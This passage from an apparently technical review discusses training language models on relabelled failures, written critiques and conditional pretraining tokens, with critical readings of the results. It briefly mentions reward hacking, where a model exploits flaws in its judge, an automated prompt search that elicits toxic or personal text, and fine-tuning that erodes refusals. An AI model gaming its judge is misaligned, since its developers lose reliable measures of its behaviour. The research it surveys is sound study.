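3. Write a new request and check it. GPT-4o-mini writes a request that the trajectory would satisfy, about as complex as the original and natural enough for a real user. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, then judges independently whether the trajectory fulfils it. GPT-4o-mini gets up to three attempts.
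4. Package the result. The trajectory becomes a supervised example under the new request, and also half of a preference pair.

The preference pair has an unusual form. DPO normally compares two answers to one prompt, but AgentHER compares one trajectory $\tau$ under two prompts, the new request $\hat g$ and the original $g$. Its loss is

$$-w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid \hat g)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid \hat g)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid g)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid g)}\right),$$

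where $w$ is the weight from the first stage and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Minimizing it makes the trajectory more probable under the new request relative to the original one. DPO's derivation doesn't strictly cover this. The reward it assumes contains an extra term that depends on the prompt, which cancels between two answers to one prompt but not between two prompts. As a way of telling the model that the trajectory suits one request and not the other, the loss still makes sense, and training without it lowered success from 26.5% to 24.0%.

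Ding tested the method on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on sites such as a shop and a map service, and on ToolBench, where the agent calls online services. GPT-3.5-turbo produced the trajectories. The WebArena trajectories included 500 successes and 3,000 failures on 612 tasks, and the other 200 tasks were used for testing. About 71.5% of the failures passed all four stages. The table shows success rates in per cent.

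| Model | WebArena, successes only | WebArena, AgentHER | ToolBench, successes only | ToolBench, AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 29.9 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.9 | 37.7 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8 | 26.5 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 24.8 | 58.3 | 69.0 |

The gains ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 points, and relabelling the 3,000 failures cost about three dollars. The improvement was largest for runs that were incomplete or violated a constraint, where the agent had gathered correct information for a slightly different question. It was only about two points for runs that ended in a tool error.

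Further tests with Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena help to explain where the gain comes from.

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures under their original requests | 13.9% |
| Failures marked as failed attempts | 14.5% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random requests | 20.4% |
| AgentHER without the confidence filter | 22.3% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

The third row tests a crude form of quality flipping, in which each trajectory follows a sentence marking the attempt as a failure. It barely improves on training without the marker and does far worse than rewriting. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of flipping and rewriting, but Ding doesn't specify whether the model was also trained on the 500 successes. If it wasn't, it had no good examples to learn from, and the comparison is unfair to flipping.

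Replacing the relabelled requests with random ones lowered AgentHER's score by 6.1 points, which Ding treats as proof that careful relabelling matters. It does matter, but a model trained with random requests still beat one trained on successes alone. So 2.6 points of AgentHER's 8.7-point gain over that baseline didn't depend on matching the request to the trajectory. The model can learn how to use a website even from a trajectory paired with the wrong request.

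These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger agents may produce fewer failures that can be relabelled. When Ding collected new failures with the improved model, a second round raised success from 26.5% to 27.9%, and a third raised it to 28.2%. The share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell to 66.0%.

### Relabelling while a robot practises

Relabelling is potentially more useful in robotics, because each attempt takes time on a physical machine. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relabels failures during the training of vision-language-action (VLA) models. If a robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead, standard training gives the attempt a reward of zero. The paper's method also treats it as a successful attempt to put the tape in the bowl.

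The method extends GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same instruction. If all eight attempts in a group fail, their rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. For groups with a low average reward, Learning from Hindsight picks one failed attempt and shows its video to a vision-language model, along with a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes an instruction that describes what the robot did, and scores all eight attempts against it. If the new instruction is to put the tape in the bowl and two attempts did that, GRPO gives those two an advantage of 1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training uses these values together with the original rewards.

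Relabelling causes a problem for GRPO that imitation doesn't have. GRPO weights each action by how much its probability has changed since sampling, but the robot chose its actions under the old instruction and now trains under the new one. An exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all the steps so far, and over a long attempt this product becomes too small to use, with a median of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which has a median of 0.94, and accept some bias in return for stable training.

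Learning from Hindsight tested the method in simulation on 40 tasks with familiar scenes and unfamiliar instructions. The method reached GRPO's final performance after about 6 training steps, while GRPO needed about 30. On three of the four sets of tasks, this means 384 attempts instead of 1,920. GRPO could use only 20–40% of its groups of attempts, and relabelling raised this to 70–80%. The test on a real robot arm covered a single task, putting the green container in the bowl. With relabelling, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO.

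Control experiments support the proposed explanation. Paraphrasing the original instruction, rescoring attempts without a new instruction and assigning random rewards each helped little. In another test, the model learned to close a microwave in 94% of attempts. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts but left the rewards unchanged, it succeeded in none. Mismatched instructions did much less damage in AgentHER, probably because its model also had 500 real successes to learn from, whereas the microwave model started with none.

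Xu and colleagues also adapted HIR to robots by having the model imitate each relabelled attempt with a contrastive loss. After 20 steps, it succeeded in 1.5% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight. The adaptation rewrites the task instead of flipping the quality, so this result isn't evidence against flipping. If Xu and colleagues tuned it well, the result suggests that imitating a weak policy's accidental successes isn't enough here, and that the original reward and the comparison between attempts are worth keeping.

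*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses a relabelled prompt only to estimate which actions deserve credit for the outcome, not as training text.

### False relabels

A rewritten request is useful only if the output satisfies it. This is easy to ensure when the new request includes only requirements that a program has confirmed the output meets. It is harder when a language model writes the request, because the model can describe what the agent almost did instead of what it did.

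Ding had three doctoral students rate samples of the accepted pairs. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, 5.9% of the WebArena pairs and 7.7% of the ToolBench pairs were invalid. Requiring Qwen2.5-72B to agree reduced this to 2.9% and 4.0%. Using Qwen2.5-72B for both roles gave 4.4% and 6.0%, so judges from different families catch more errors. The samples are small, however. The 2.9% is 4 pairs out of 137, and the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 7%. The filter also discards many valid pairs, since the raters found 39% of the rejected WebArena pairs valid.

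One of Ding's examples appears to be a false relabel. A user asked which of their open issues on a software project had not been updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them to 8 with recent updates, and reported 8 open issues, all recent. By these numbers, three issues matched the request, so the agent had made a mistake, but the failure detector concluded that none did. The new request asks for a list of all open issues with their labels and dates. The trajectory contains this information, but the agent's final answer mentions 8 issues instead of 11 and doesn't list them. Both judges accepted the pair with high confidence. A model trained on it would learn to answer a request for a list with an incorrect count.

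The judges may have missed this because AgentHER defines a valid request by what the agent observed, not by what it told the user. The pseudocode also has a gap that lets the algorithm accept a request as a fallback without the second judge seeing it, if GPT-4o-mini's confidence in the request is slightly below the threshold. A more confident request that the second judge rejects can't be accepted this way.

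Ding estimates how much error is tolerable. If a fraction $p$ of the accepted pairs is valid, each valid pair brings a benefit $\Delta$ and each false one does harm of at most $\varepsilon$, then relabelling pays as long as

$$p\,\Delta > (1-p)\,\varepsilon.$$

With $p = 0.971$, a false pair could do about 33 times as much harm as a valid one does good before the total harm outweighed the total benefit. This assumes that errors are independent. If the judges keep accepting the same kind of mistake, as they might with incomplete final answers, the errors form a consistent pattern that the model will probably learn.

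Other methods try to avoid producing false labels. In Learning from Hindsight, the vision-language model can answer "Nothing" when the robot touched no object, and it can score an attempt as unsure, which counts as half a success. Removing either option reduced the gains. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a more direct check, in which the agent attempts the new task afresh and is scored on that attempt. The results go into a written knowledge base instead of the model's parameters. A second attempt takes more work than asking a judge, but it prevents an unfinished task from counting as a success because of a generous description.

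### Drift towards tasks nobody asked for

Correct relabels can still distort training, because the agent's failures determine the new tasks. Rewriting tends to make requests easier. In another of Ding's examples, a user wants a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu that opens late on Sundays. No such restaurant exists, so the new request is for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, which the trajectory answers well. But a model trained on many such pairs may learn to recommend the best-rated restaurant even when the user insists on a Michelin star.

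Supervised training on the new pair does not prevent this, because it never shows the model that the same answer was unacceptable under the original request. AgentHER's preference loss provides that signal, as does the zero reward that the replay method keeps for the full list of requirements. This is a strong reason to retain the failed example alongside its relabelled version.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues also control which failures the model replays. Early in training, they favour answers the model was uncertain about, for variety. They then gradually give more weight to the share of requirements an answer met, so that the shortened requests stay close to the full ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.0% on IFEval with this schedule, compared with 79.5% when failures were chosen at random.

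Ding measured drift by grouping requests into 18 types. The original successes covered 11 types and the relabelled failures covered 14, including price comparisons and searches across several sites, neither of which appeared among the successes. Relabelling therefore broadens the data, though users may not want the added tasks in those proportions.

An instruction that mentions only the outcome can also be misleading. An agent that was trying to do something else may have taken a long detour, which the instruction then presents as the normal route. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) addresses this in agents that navigate by written directions. Its new instruction describes the whole path instead of only the destination, so it includes the detour.

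The microwave experiment gives some evidence that a model can distinguish the original task from the relabelled one. Early in training, the robot often handled a mug when told to close the microwave, and the relabelled data rewarded it for doing so under instructions about the mug. By the end, it had stopped reaching for the mug when told to close the microwave.

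## Can written feedback itself be the label?

A rewritten instruction describes what an output achieved. A critique can also describe how good the output was and in which respects, in whatever words the judge chooses. Models can learn from critiques used as labels. In the main experiment, critiques worked about as well as scores from the same judge, although the critiques were less specific than the method allows and the judge could see the correct answers.

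### From preset phrases to free comments

The method in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* trains in rounds like Quark, but its labels are words instead of new tokens. For summaries of Reddit posts, the labels run from "Excellent" to "Horrible". Both kinds of label carry the same information, because a reward model sorts the summaries into five groups either way. In comparisons with summaries from a PPO model, GPT-4 chose those from the model trained on words 50% of the time and those from a model trained on reward tokens 36% of the time. The two models' average rewards were closer, at 3.58 and 3.52 respectively. This is fairly direct evidence that a label works better when the model has already learned its meaning.

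When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a free-form comment on each summary, six rounds of training left the model about where it began. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's in 51% of cases, and the average reward fell slightly, from 2.89 to 2.82. GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes made contradictory comments on the same summary, which may explain the failure. A small model may also have trouble recognizing that differently worded comments mean nearly the same thing. GPT-3.5-Turbo was more consistent when it had to choose a preset phrase. In a dialogue experiment with such phrases, the number of answers it rated "Harmless and very helpful" rose by 49%, and the number it rated "Harmful" fell by half.

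### Training a feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues returned to free-form feedback in 2025 with a stronger model and critic. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-base on Big-Math, which has 251,000 maths problems, and WebInstruct, which covers many fields and has questions with answers that are hard to check with simple rules. The offline stage has four steps.

1. The base model writes eight answers to each problem.
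2. The developer drops every problem on which all eight answers are right or all are wrong, then picks one right and one wrong answer to each remaining problem.
3. GPT-5-nano writes a critique of each answer and gives it a score from 0 to 10.
4. The model trains on each answer for one epoch, with the critique in front of the problem between two special tokens.

In the ideal case, the resulting feedback-conditional policy (FCP) matches the base distribution reweighted by each answer's probability of receiving the given critique. Favourable critiques, selected by their scores, form a pool for the online stage, which repeats three steps.

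1. For each problem, the developer draws a critique from the pool and samples four answers with that critique in front.
2. GPT-5-nano writes a fresh critique of each answer.
3. The model trains on each answer with the fresh critique in front.

In this stage, the model learns from the differences between the critiques requested and the critiques received. If every answer received exactly the critique requested, the training would not change the model on average.

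The procedure needs many critiques. Each sampling step produces 8,192 answers to 2,048 problems. Accuracy peaked within about 30 steps, by which time GPT-5-nano had written roughly 246,000 critiques.

### What the critiques contain

A single prompt asks GPT-5-nano to write a casual comment as a user, write an assessment as a professional reviewer, and give the score. The reviewer considers correctness, rigour, completeness and clarity, but the prompt restricts the reviewer's summary to general description and forbids it to mention where the answer goes wrong. A comment that an answer "treats clock times as ordinary numbers" would break this rule. Luo and colleagues print only general sample critiques, such as "Correct and clear". These labels are similar in content to SteerLM's lines of grades, but written in words.

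General labels suit the method because the user has to write the favourable critique before any answer exists. Anyone can ask for a correct and concise answer to a new problem. The most specific part of a critique is the hardest to reuse as a request, because the user must already understand the problem to name the mistake to avoid. General labels can still distinguish a correct but redundant answer from a compact one full of typos, although both might score 0.8, as Luo and colleagues point out.

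Luo and colleagues say that FCP works without verifiers, score conversion or data filtering. This is true of the training loss but not of the whole experiment. GPT-5-nano is given the reference answer when it writes a critique. Correctness also determines which problems and answers enter the offline data, and the scores determine which critiques count as favourable. Selecting problems by correctness leaves out most of the hardest ones. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have only an 8% chance of including a right answer.

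### Results against reinforcement learning

The table shows accuracy in per cent on five maths benchmarks. GRPO learned from the scores that GPT-5-nano gave under the same prompt.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.7 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 13.3 | 75.7 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Filtering, then GRPO | 25.8 | 9.2 | 75.1 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 37.1 |
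| FCP, offline then online | 25.0 | 7.5 | 76.5 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 38.7 |

FCP's lead over GRPO is negligible. Two more right answers in 120 attempts at the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school competition, would be enough to produce it. There were 30 problems, and Luo and colleagues ran each test four times. On three benchmarks of general reasoning, FCP averaged 47.8%, against 47.5% for filtering followed by GRPO and 43.9% for GRPO alone. The maths-trained models scored about the same on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, at 39.0% for FCP and 38.5% for GRPO.

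Training settings mattered more than the choice between FCP and GRPO. With one update per sampling step, FCP averaged 35.3% on maths. Sampling four times as many problems and making four updates per step raised this to 38.7%, the figure in the table. A smaller batch with one update gave 37.7%. Luo and colleagues don't report a similar search for GRPO.

The GRPO runs also took their reward from a small language model's score, which is less reliable than an exact check of the final answer. Using the same judge for both methods is a fair way to compare written feedback with numerical scores, but it doesn't show how FCP would compare with GRPO trained on exact checks.

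Later in training, GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's answers higher scores than FCP's, although the two models were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that FCP avoids reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its judge. That is possible, but the score also covers clarity and rigour, so GRPO's answers may have been better explained.

Luo and colleagues also tried critique fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the critique after reading the answer. With the same brief feedback, that model averaged 9.1% on maths, far below its 27.0% before fine-tuning. They attribute this to the lack of detail in the critiques. Training on short comments may also have made the model less likely to work through a problem.

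### Steering with critiques

Luo and colleagues separately tested on MATH500 how strongly the label affects the answers. They placed each of four critiques from the offline data in front of the problems. They also gave each critique to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, and told it that its answer should receive that critique.

| Critique | FCP accuracy | FCP answers with code | FCP average length | Accuracy of the Instruct model |
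|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable in every respect | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 | 76.2% |
| Unfavourable in every respect | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 | 77.4% |
| Correct but wordy | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 | 77.5% |
| Correct and clear, with unnecessary code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 | 76.6% |

FCP clearly learned to use the labels, while the Instruct model largely ignored them. But the labels lower accuracy much more than they raise it. Compared with the base model's 63.8% on this benchmark, the favourable critique added 4.7 points and the unfavourable one removed 46.7. If the conditioning worked perfectly, nearly every answer under "correct" would be right, because the critic could compare the final answers with the reference. But the trained model can't reliably tell in advance which line of reasoning will lead to a right answer.

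The last two critiques describe the answer as correct, but accuracy under both is lower than the base model's. The labels seem to affect several qualities at once. Code appears in more than half of the answers under the unfavourable critique and in less than a quarter under the favourable one, so answers with code were probably worse in the training data. A user who mentions code then also gets some of the errors that usually appeared alongside code in that data.

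### Can the model combine the good parts of mixed critiques?

Much real feedback mixes praise and criticism. When a model writes Python functions to flatten a list, one may be correct but clumsy and another neat but faulty, and few or none may be both correct and neat. Luo and colleagues hope that a model trained on such feedback can combine the two qualities when a user asks for both. They compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing after seeing only pictures of bananas on tables and of people surfing.

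Bayes' rule shows what the model would have to do. Let $c_1$ be a comment on correctness and $c_2$ a comment on style. If each comment depends only on the problem and the answer, and not on the other comment, then

$$p(y \mid x, c_1, c_2) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p(c_1 \mid x, y)\; p(c_2 \mid x, y).$$

A model could learn from one set of answers how "correct" changes the probabilities, learn from another how "neat" changes them, and apply both changes when a label contains both words. The loss doesn't require this, since it doesn't cover labels that never occurred in training.

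None of Luo and colleagues' experiments isolates the ability to combine qualities that were praised separately. Their training data include critiques that are favourable in every respect, and the online stage conditions the model on critiques of that kind, so the model can succeed by imitating answers that earned full praise. A proper test would remove every answer praised as both correct and neat, train on the rest, and then request answers that are both. If the model still produced correct and neat answers more often than one trained only on comments about correctness, it would have combined what it learned about each quality.

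### Casual comments from users

Users comment on answers far more often than professional reviewers do. To test how much feedback quality matters, Luo and colleagues trained a model only on casual comments, such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." It averaged 32.8% on maths, 5.8 points above the base model but below the 35.3% achieved with reviewer-style feedback under the same settings.

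This suggests that the tone of the feedback matters fairly little. It is weaker evidence about feedback from real users, because GPT-5-nano had the reference answer even when it wrote the casual comments. Real users often can't tell whether a solution is right. Suppose that a model solves 10% of problems and that users judge both right and wrong answers accurately 90% of the time. They would correctly praise 9% of all answers and mistakenly praise another 9%, so only half of the answers they praise would be right.

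The way the offline data is selected would hide most of this problem. It includes one right and one wrong answer per question, so 90% of the praised answers would be correct even with these unreliable users. A developer with only user comments can't make that selection, and the online stage doesn't use it. The result for casual comments is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what real comments would achieve.

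### When praise for brevity shortens the answers

Many favourable critiques praise an answer for being concise. When Luo and colleagues used these critiques as requests in the online stage, the answers became steadily shorter and the training loss became unstable. They suggest a feedback loop in which the model writes a short answer, the critic praises its brevity, and training on that answer paired with that praise makes later answers even shorter.

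Repeated rounds can amplify even a mild preference. If a 300-word answer is 1.5 times as likely as a 400-word one to be praised for brevity, ten ideal rounds of requesting that praise multiply the shorter answer's probability relative to the longer one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Short answers are a particular problem in maths, where models often need to write out their reasoning to reach the right result.

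Removing the critiques that mention length solved the problem, and answers then grew longer during training, as they do with GRPO. But this fix requires the developer to inspect the favourable critiques and decide which kinds of praise are safe to request. Brevity was easy to notice because length is easy to measure, whereas a gradual shift towards a confident tone, for example, could go unnoticed for longer.

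### Feedback as a goal and as information

FCP treats a critique as a goal, so a model given "wrong, but concise" should produce an answer that would earn this comment. Several methods from 2026 instead treat the critique as information about a failed attempt, so a model given the same words should correct the mistake. The critique can be as specific as the judge likes, since the model applies it to the same problem. Training then teaches the model to make the improvement without seeing feedback, so users don't need to add a label to their requests. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* and place FCP, Chain of Hindsight and Hindsight Instruction Relabeling among the methods that treat feedback as a goal. They object that these methods don't use the feedback to work out which part of a failed answer was at fault.

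A survey by Tayal and colleagues describes feedback-conditioned training as learning from an input, a critique of a first answer and a revised answer. The survey includes FCP in this category, but FCP trains on the answer that received the critique and involves no revision. The survey's warning that models may learn to follow mistaken critiques applies most directly to revision. In FCP, a mistaken critique does its harm during training, by labeling a bad answer as good.

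SDPO, a method from Hübotter and colleagues, shows the model feedback on its answer and recalculates the probability of every token in that answer. For a program that crashed, the feedback could be the error message. Tokens that look like mistakes in light of the message become less probable, and the model then trains to match the new probabilities without seeing the feedback. On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. Error messages account for only part of this gain, because SDPO also shows the model a correct solution whenever another of its attempts succeeded. In a shorter comparison, the model scored 39.9% with messages alone, 42.6% with its own solutions alone and 48.3% with both. SDPO requires a model that can already use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

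Other methods have the model write a second attempt. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train models to imitate people, such as students who make mistakes in maths. A judge comments on each attempt, the model uses the comment to try again, and GRPO compares all the attempts from both stages. This method averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO without comments, although plain GRPO scored higher on two of the tasks. *MulFeRL* (2026) applies verbal feedback to problems on which every attempt fails, which GRPO alone can't learn from. The Hübotter and Sun papers compare their methods with GRPO but not with FCP, so their gains don't show that a critique is more useful as information than as a goal.

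## What changes when the labels are added during pretraining?

Most of the methods so far start from a model that has already learned to imitate bad text. Korbak and colleagues instead add labels from the first step of pretraining. People can't judge billions of sentences, so a program has to supply the labels. Filtering also does more harm at this stage, because the model is still learning language and facts from the text that a filter would discard.

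### Labelling every sentence

Korbak and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2-small architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, about the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size. They used three tasks, each with its own automatic scorer.

| Task | Training text | Unit that gets a label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Sentence | Probability of toxicity, according to the classifier Detoxify |
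| Personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Sentence | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character |
| Code style | 1.5 million Python files | Line | Violations of PEP8, Python's style guide, per character |

Each sentence or line gets a good token before it if its score is acceptable and a bad token otherwise. A single detected piece of personal information or code style violation makes the whole sentence or line bad.

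The model learns to predict the good and bad tokens along with the text, so it could write a bad token halfway through a sample and follow it with bad text. Korbak and colleagues prevent this by setting the bad token's probability to zero. For toxicity and personal information they also block further good tokens, so a single good token at the start has to influence a sample of up to 128 tokens. They also leave a random 1% of segments unlabelled in training, which slightly improved general ability and hardly affected the rate of bad text.

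"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared conditional training with plain pretraining and four other ways of using the scores. Filtering repeats the documents it keeps until the model has seen the same number of tokens as under the other methods. Unlikelihood training applies its penalty to every token of a bad segment. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a segment's loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where the reward $R$ is the negative of the score. Advantage-weighted regression uses the advantage instead of the reward.

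### Less bad text at little cost

Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 samples from each model with the same program that had scored the training text. They measured general ability by the KL divergence from GPT-3, which is low if the model assigns high probability to text generated by GPT-3. This measure favours plain training, since GPT-3 was trained that way.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, about a thirteenth of its level under plain training. Of the five methods that use feedback, it had both the lowest toxicity and the smallest divergence from GPT-3. It also had the lowest score for personal information. Filtering produced the fewest style violations in code and came second on the other two tasks, but it had the largest loss of general ability of any method on personal information and code. (A figure caption ranks conditional training first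 on code style as well, which contradicts the text.)

The two reward-weighted methods barely reduced bad text. For reward-weighted regression, the settings explain much of this. On toxicity, $\beta$ was 1 and the reward ranged from −1 to 0, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still got 37% of the weight of a harmless one. On personal information, $\beta$ was 10. One phone number in a sentence of 100 characters gives a reward of −0.01 and a weight of 0.999, so training on that sentence is nearly the same as ordinary training.

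Further tests of ability mostly support conditional training. It was slightly better than plain training at predicting the last word of a passage, and nearly matched it on a set of language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, all five feedback methods did worse than plain training in most comparisons. Only filtering caught up, and it did so when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Tidy code evidently isn't always correct, and asking the model for tidiness may even make its code less likely to work.

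Korbak and colleagues also searched for prompts that elicit bad text. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, received four of the most effective prompts so far and wrote 20 more like them. The model under test then continued each new prompt 512 times. Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust methods. After ten rounds, conditional training's scores on toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than plain training's. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. Every model's score was still rising in the tenth round, so a longer search would have found worse prompts. The good token stayed in front of the prompt throughout, so the attacker couldn't interfere with the label.

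### Whole documents against single sentences

The comparison with filtering isn't quite even, because filtering removes whole documents, whereas conditional training labels individual sentences or lines. In his thesis, Korbak calls this an "unfortunate mismatch" and explains that filtering parts of documents would have required further changes to let the model generate complete ones.

A document might have 40 sentences, 39 with a toxicity score of 0.0005 and one with a score of 0.9. Its average score is 0.023, above the filtering cut-off of about 0.0008, so the filter discards all 40 sentences. Conditional training keeps them all and, with a cut-off of about 0.0006 per sentence, labels 39 good and one bad.

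Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. Some of the advantage over filtering therefore probably comes from judging text in smaller pieces, and a filter that did the same might get the same benefit. It could leave a bad sentence in the context but skip the loss on it.

Unlikelihood training with a penalty weight of zero is identical to this finer filter, and the weight chosen for code was only 0.01. That model reduced style violations only slightly and had the worst results on HumanEval, which is weak evidence against the idea that a finer filter would have done as well. But even a small weight can matter, because the penalty grows without limit as the model becomes certain of a token. The methods also behaved least typically on code.

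### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also took plain models that had completed 50% or 90% of their pretraining and trained them with feedback for the remainder. No fine-tuning method matched conditional pretraining on any task. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. The difference was larger under attack, where the model with labels throughout needed ten rounds of the prompt search to reach a score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

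"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" concludes that learning good behaviour from the outset is better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the models differ in how much feedback they received as well as when. One saw 3.32 billion labelled tokens, another 1.66 billion and the third about 0.33 billion. Adding new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary also hurt its performance for the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. The experiment does show that labelling a small final portion of the data is a poor substitute for labelling all of it, and even that portion is larger than the share of training developers usually give to fine-tuning.

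### What discarded text teaches

Unlike a pretrained model, a new model still has to learn grammar and facts, and it can learn them from both good and bad text. For example, a rude forum post about engine repair can teach it something about engines.

Filtering can remove a large share of pretraining data. One filter in *CuraWeb* (2026) scores web documents for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops any document that falls short on any of the four. After simpler rules have removed malformed pages, this filter reduces the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Sampling more outputs from the model may be enough to replace a third of a fine-tuning set, but 11 billion web documents are much harder to replace.

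A model trained on filtered data may also be worse at recognizing bad text. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a related effect on behaviour in models of 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to refuse harmful requests and then trained it on maths problems, which tends to weaken such refusals. Afterwards, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and one pretrained only on text with the safest rating complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues attribute the increase to the filtered model's lack of exposure to unsafe text. The strict filter also removed a lot of mildly sensitive material, such as accounts of historical atrocities, so the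 result may be less applicable to a filter that removes only the most harmful text.

Filtering can still be worthwhile if a model would learn little from the discarded text, and developers continue to use it. For example, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining text. They later trained a separate model on safety data to serve as one of two teachers for the final model.

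### Scores, instructions and source names

Other pretraining labels are written in words. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) tests two ways of adding them. MEDA adds a toxicity score, such as "toxicity: 0.1", to the text, and INST adds a sentence that identifies the text as a toxic or non-toxic post. When the model is used, the prompt includes the label for non-toxic text. The two methods cut the probability of toxic output by 54% and 61%, without hurting performance on five standard language tasks.

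Only some of the pretraining data may need labels. Korbak and colleagues note that Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2 (2023) with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. Even scoring all of it takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the scorer can be a much smaller model.

The label can also be the source of the text, as in OpenChat. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of each document's source website before its text. They call the method MeCo, for metadata conditioning then cooldown. The first 90% of training uses these labels, and the last 10%, the cooldown, uses plain text so that the model also works without a label. Unlike Korbak and colleagues, they exclude the labels from the loss.

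Most of the experiments use a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. The table shows the model's average score on ten knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with no label in the prompt.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 55.7 |
| Plain text, filtered for quality | 56.0 |
| Plain text, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| Labels for 90%, then plain text | 56.7 |
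| Labels for a random 90%, mixed with plain text | 56.4 |
| Labels throughout | 50.3 |

Adding labels gave the same gain as training on 50% more text. Labels also helped models of 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, though Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

Labels have a small lead over filtering. The filter kept the best 70% of a larger pool, but the same classifier had already selected that pool from a broader collection, so every row already had most of the benefit of filtering. Gao and colleagues therefore don't claim that labels generally beat filtering, and they point out that a developer can use both.

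Using labels throughout pretraining gives a low score because a model trained only on labelled text does badly when the label is missing, even on ordinary benchmarks. This matters for any labelled pretraining. The 1% of unlabelled segments in Korbak's experiments serves the same purpose as the cooldown, on a smaller scale.

Replacing each site's name with a random string left the average unchanged at 56.7. The labels therefore help by showing which documents belong together, even when they have no meaning themselves. This fits the theoretical result of Wang, Zhang and colleagues that one model trained with source labels can learn several related sources more accurately than separate models can. It also means that when quality labels improve general ability, the judgements in them need not be the cause.

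Meaningful names are still useful for steering. On a test of common sense, without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no label, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address before the prompt also made the output less toxic. This had some effect even on a model trained without labels, which had presumably learned from ordinary text what tends to follow a mention of Wikipedia.

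### A tag within unsafe text

Maini and colleagues put the label in a different position. They mark potentially unsafe content with a special token, inserted at random places in text that a classifier rates as unsafe. The token takes up about 5% of the positions in that text and does not appear in safe text.

The model learns to predict the tag, and a search procedure uses these predictions during generation. At each step, the procedure checks how probable the tag would be as the next token after each of several possible continuations. It discards the half with the highest tag probability and picks the most probable text from the rest. Because the tag fills one in twenty positions in unsafe text and none elsewhere, its probability is about a twentieth of the probability the model assigns to the text being unsafe. This method makes explicit the prediction of whether text is unsafe, which is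 implicit in conditional training, and the search applies that prediction from outside the model.

The tag was part of a larger recipe. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model complied with after the same fine-tuning on maths problems as before.

| Pretraining data | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
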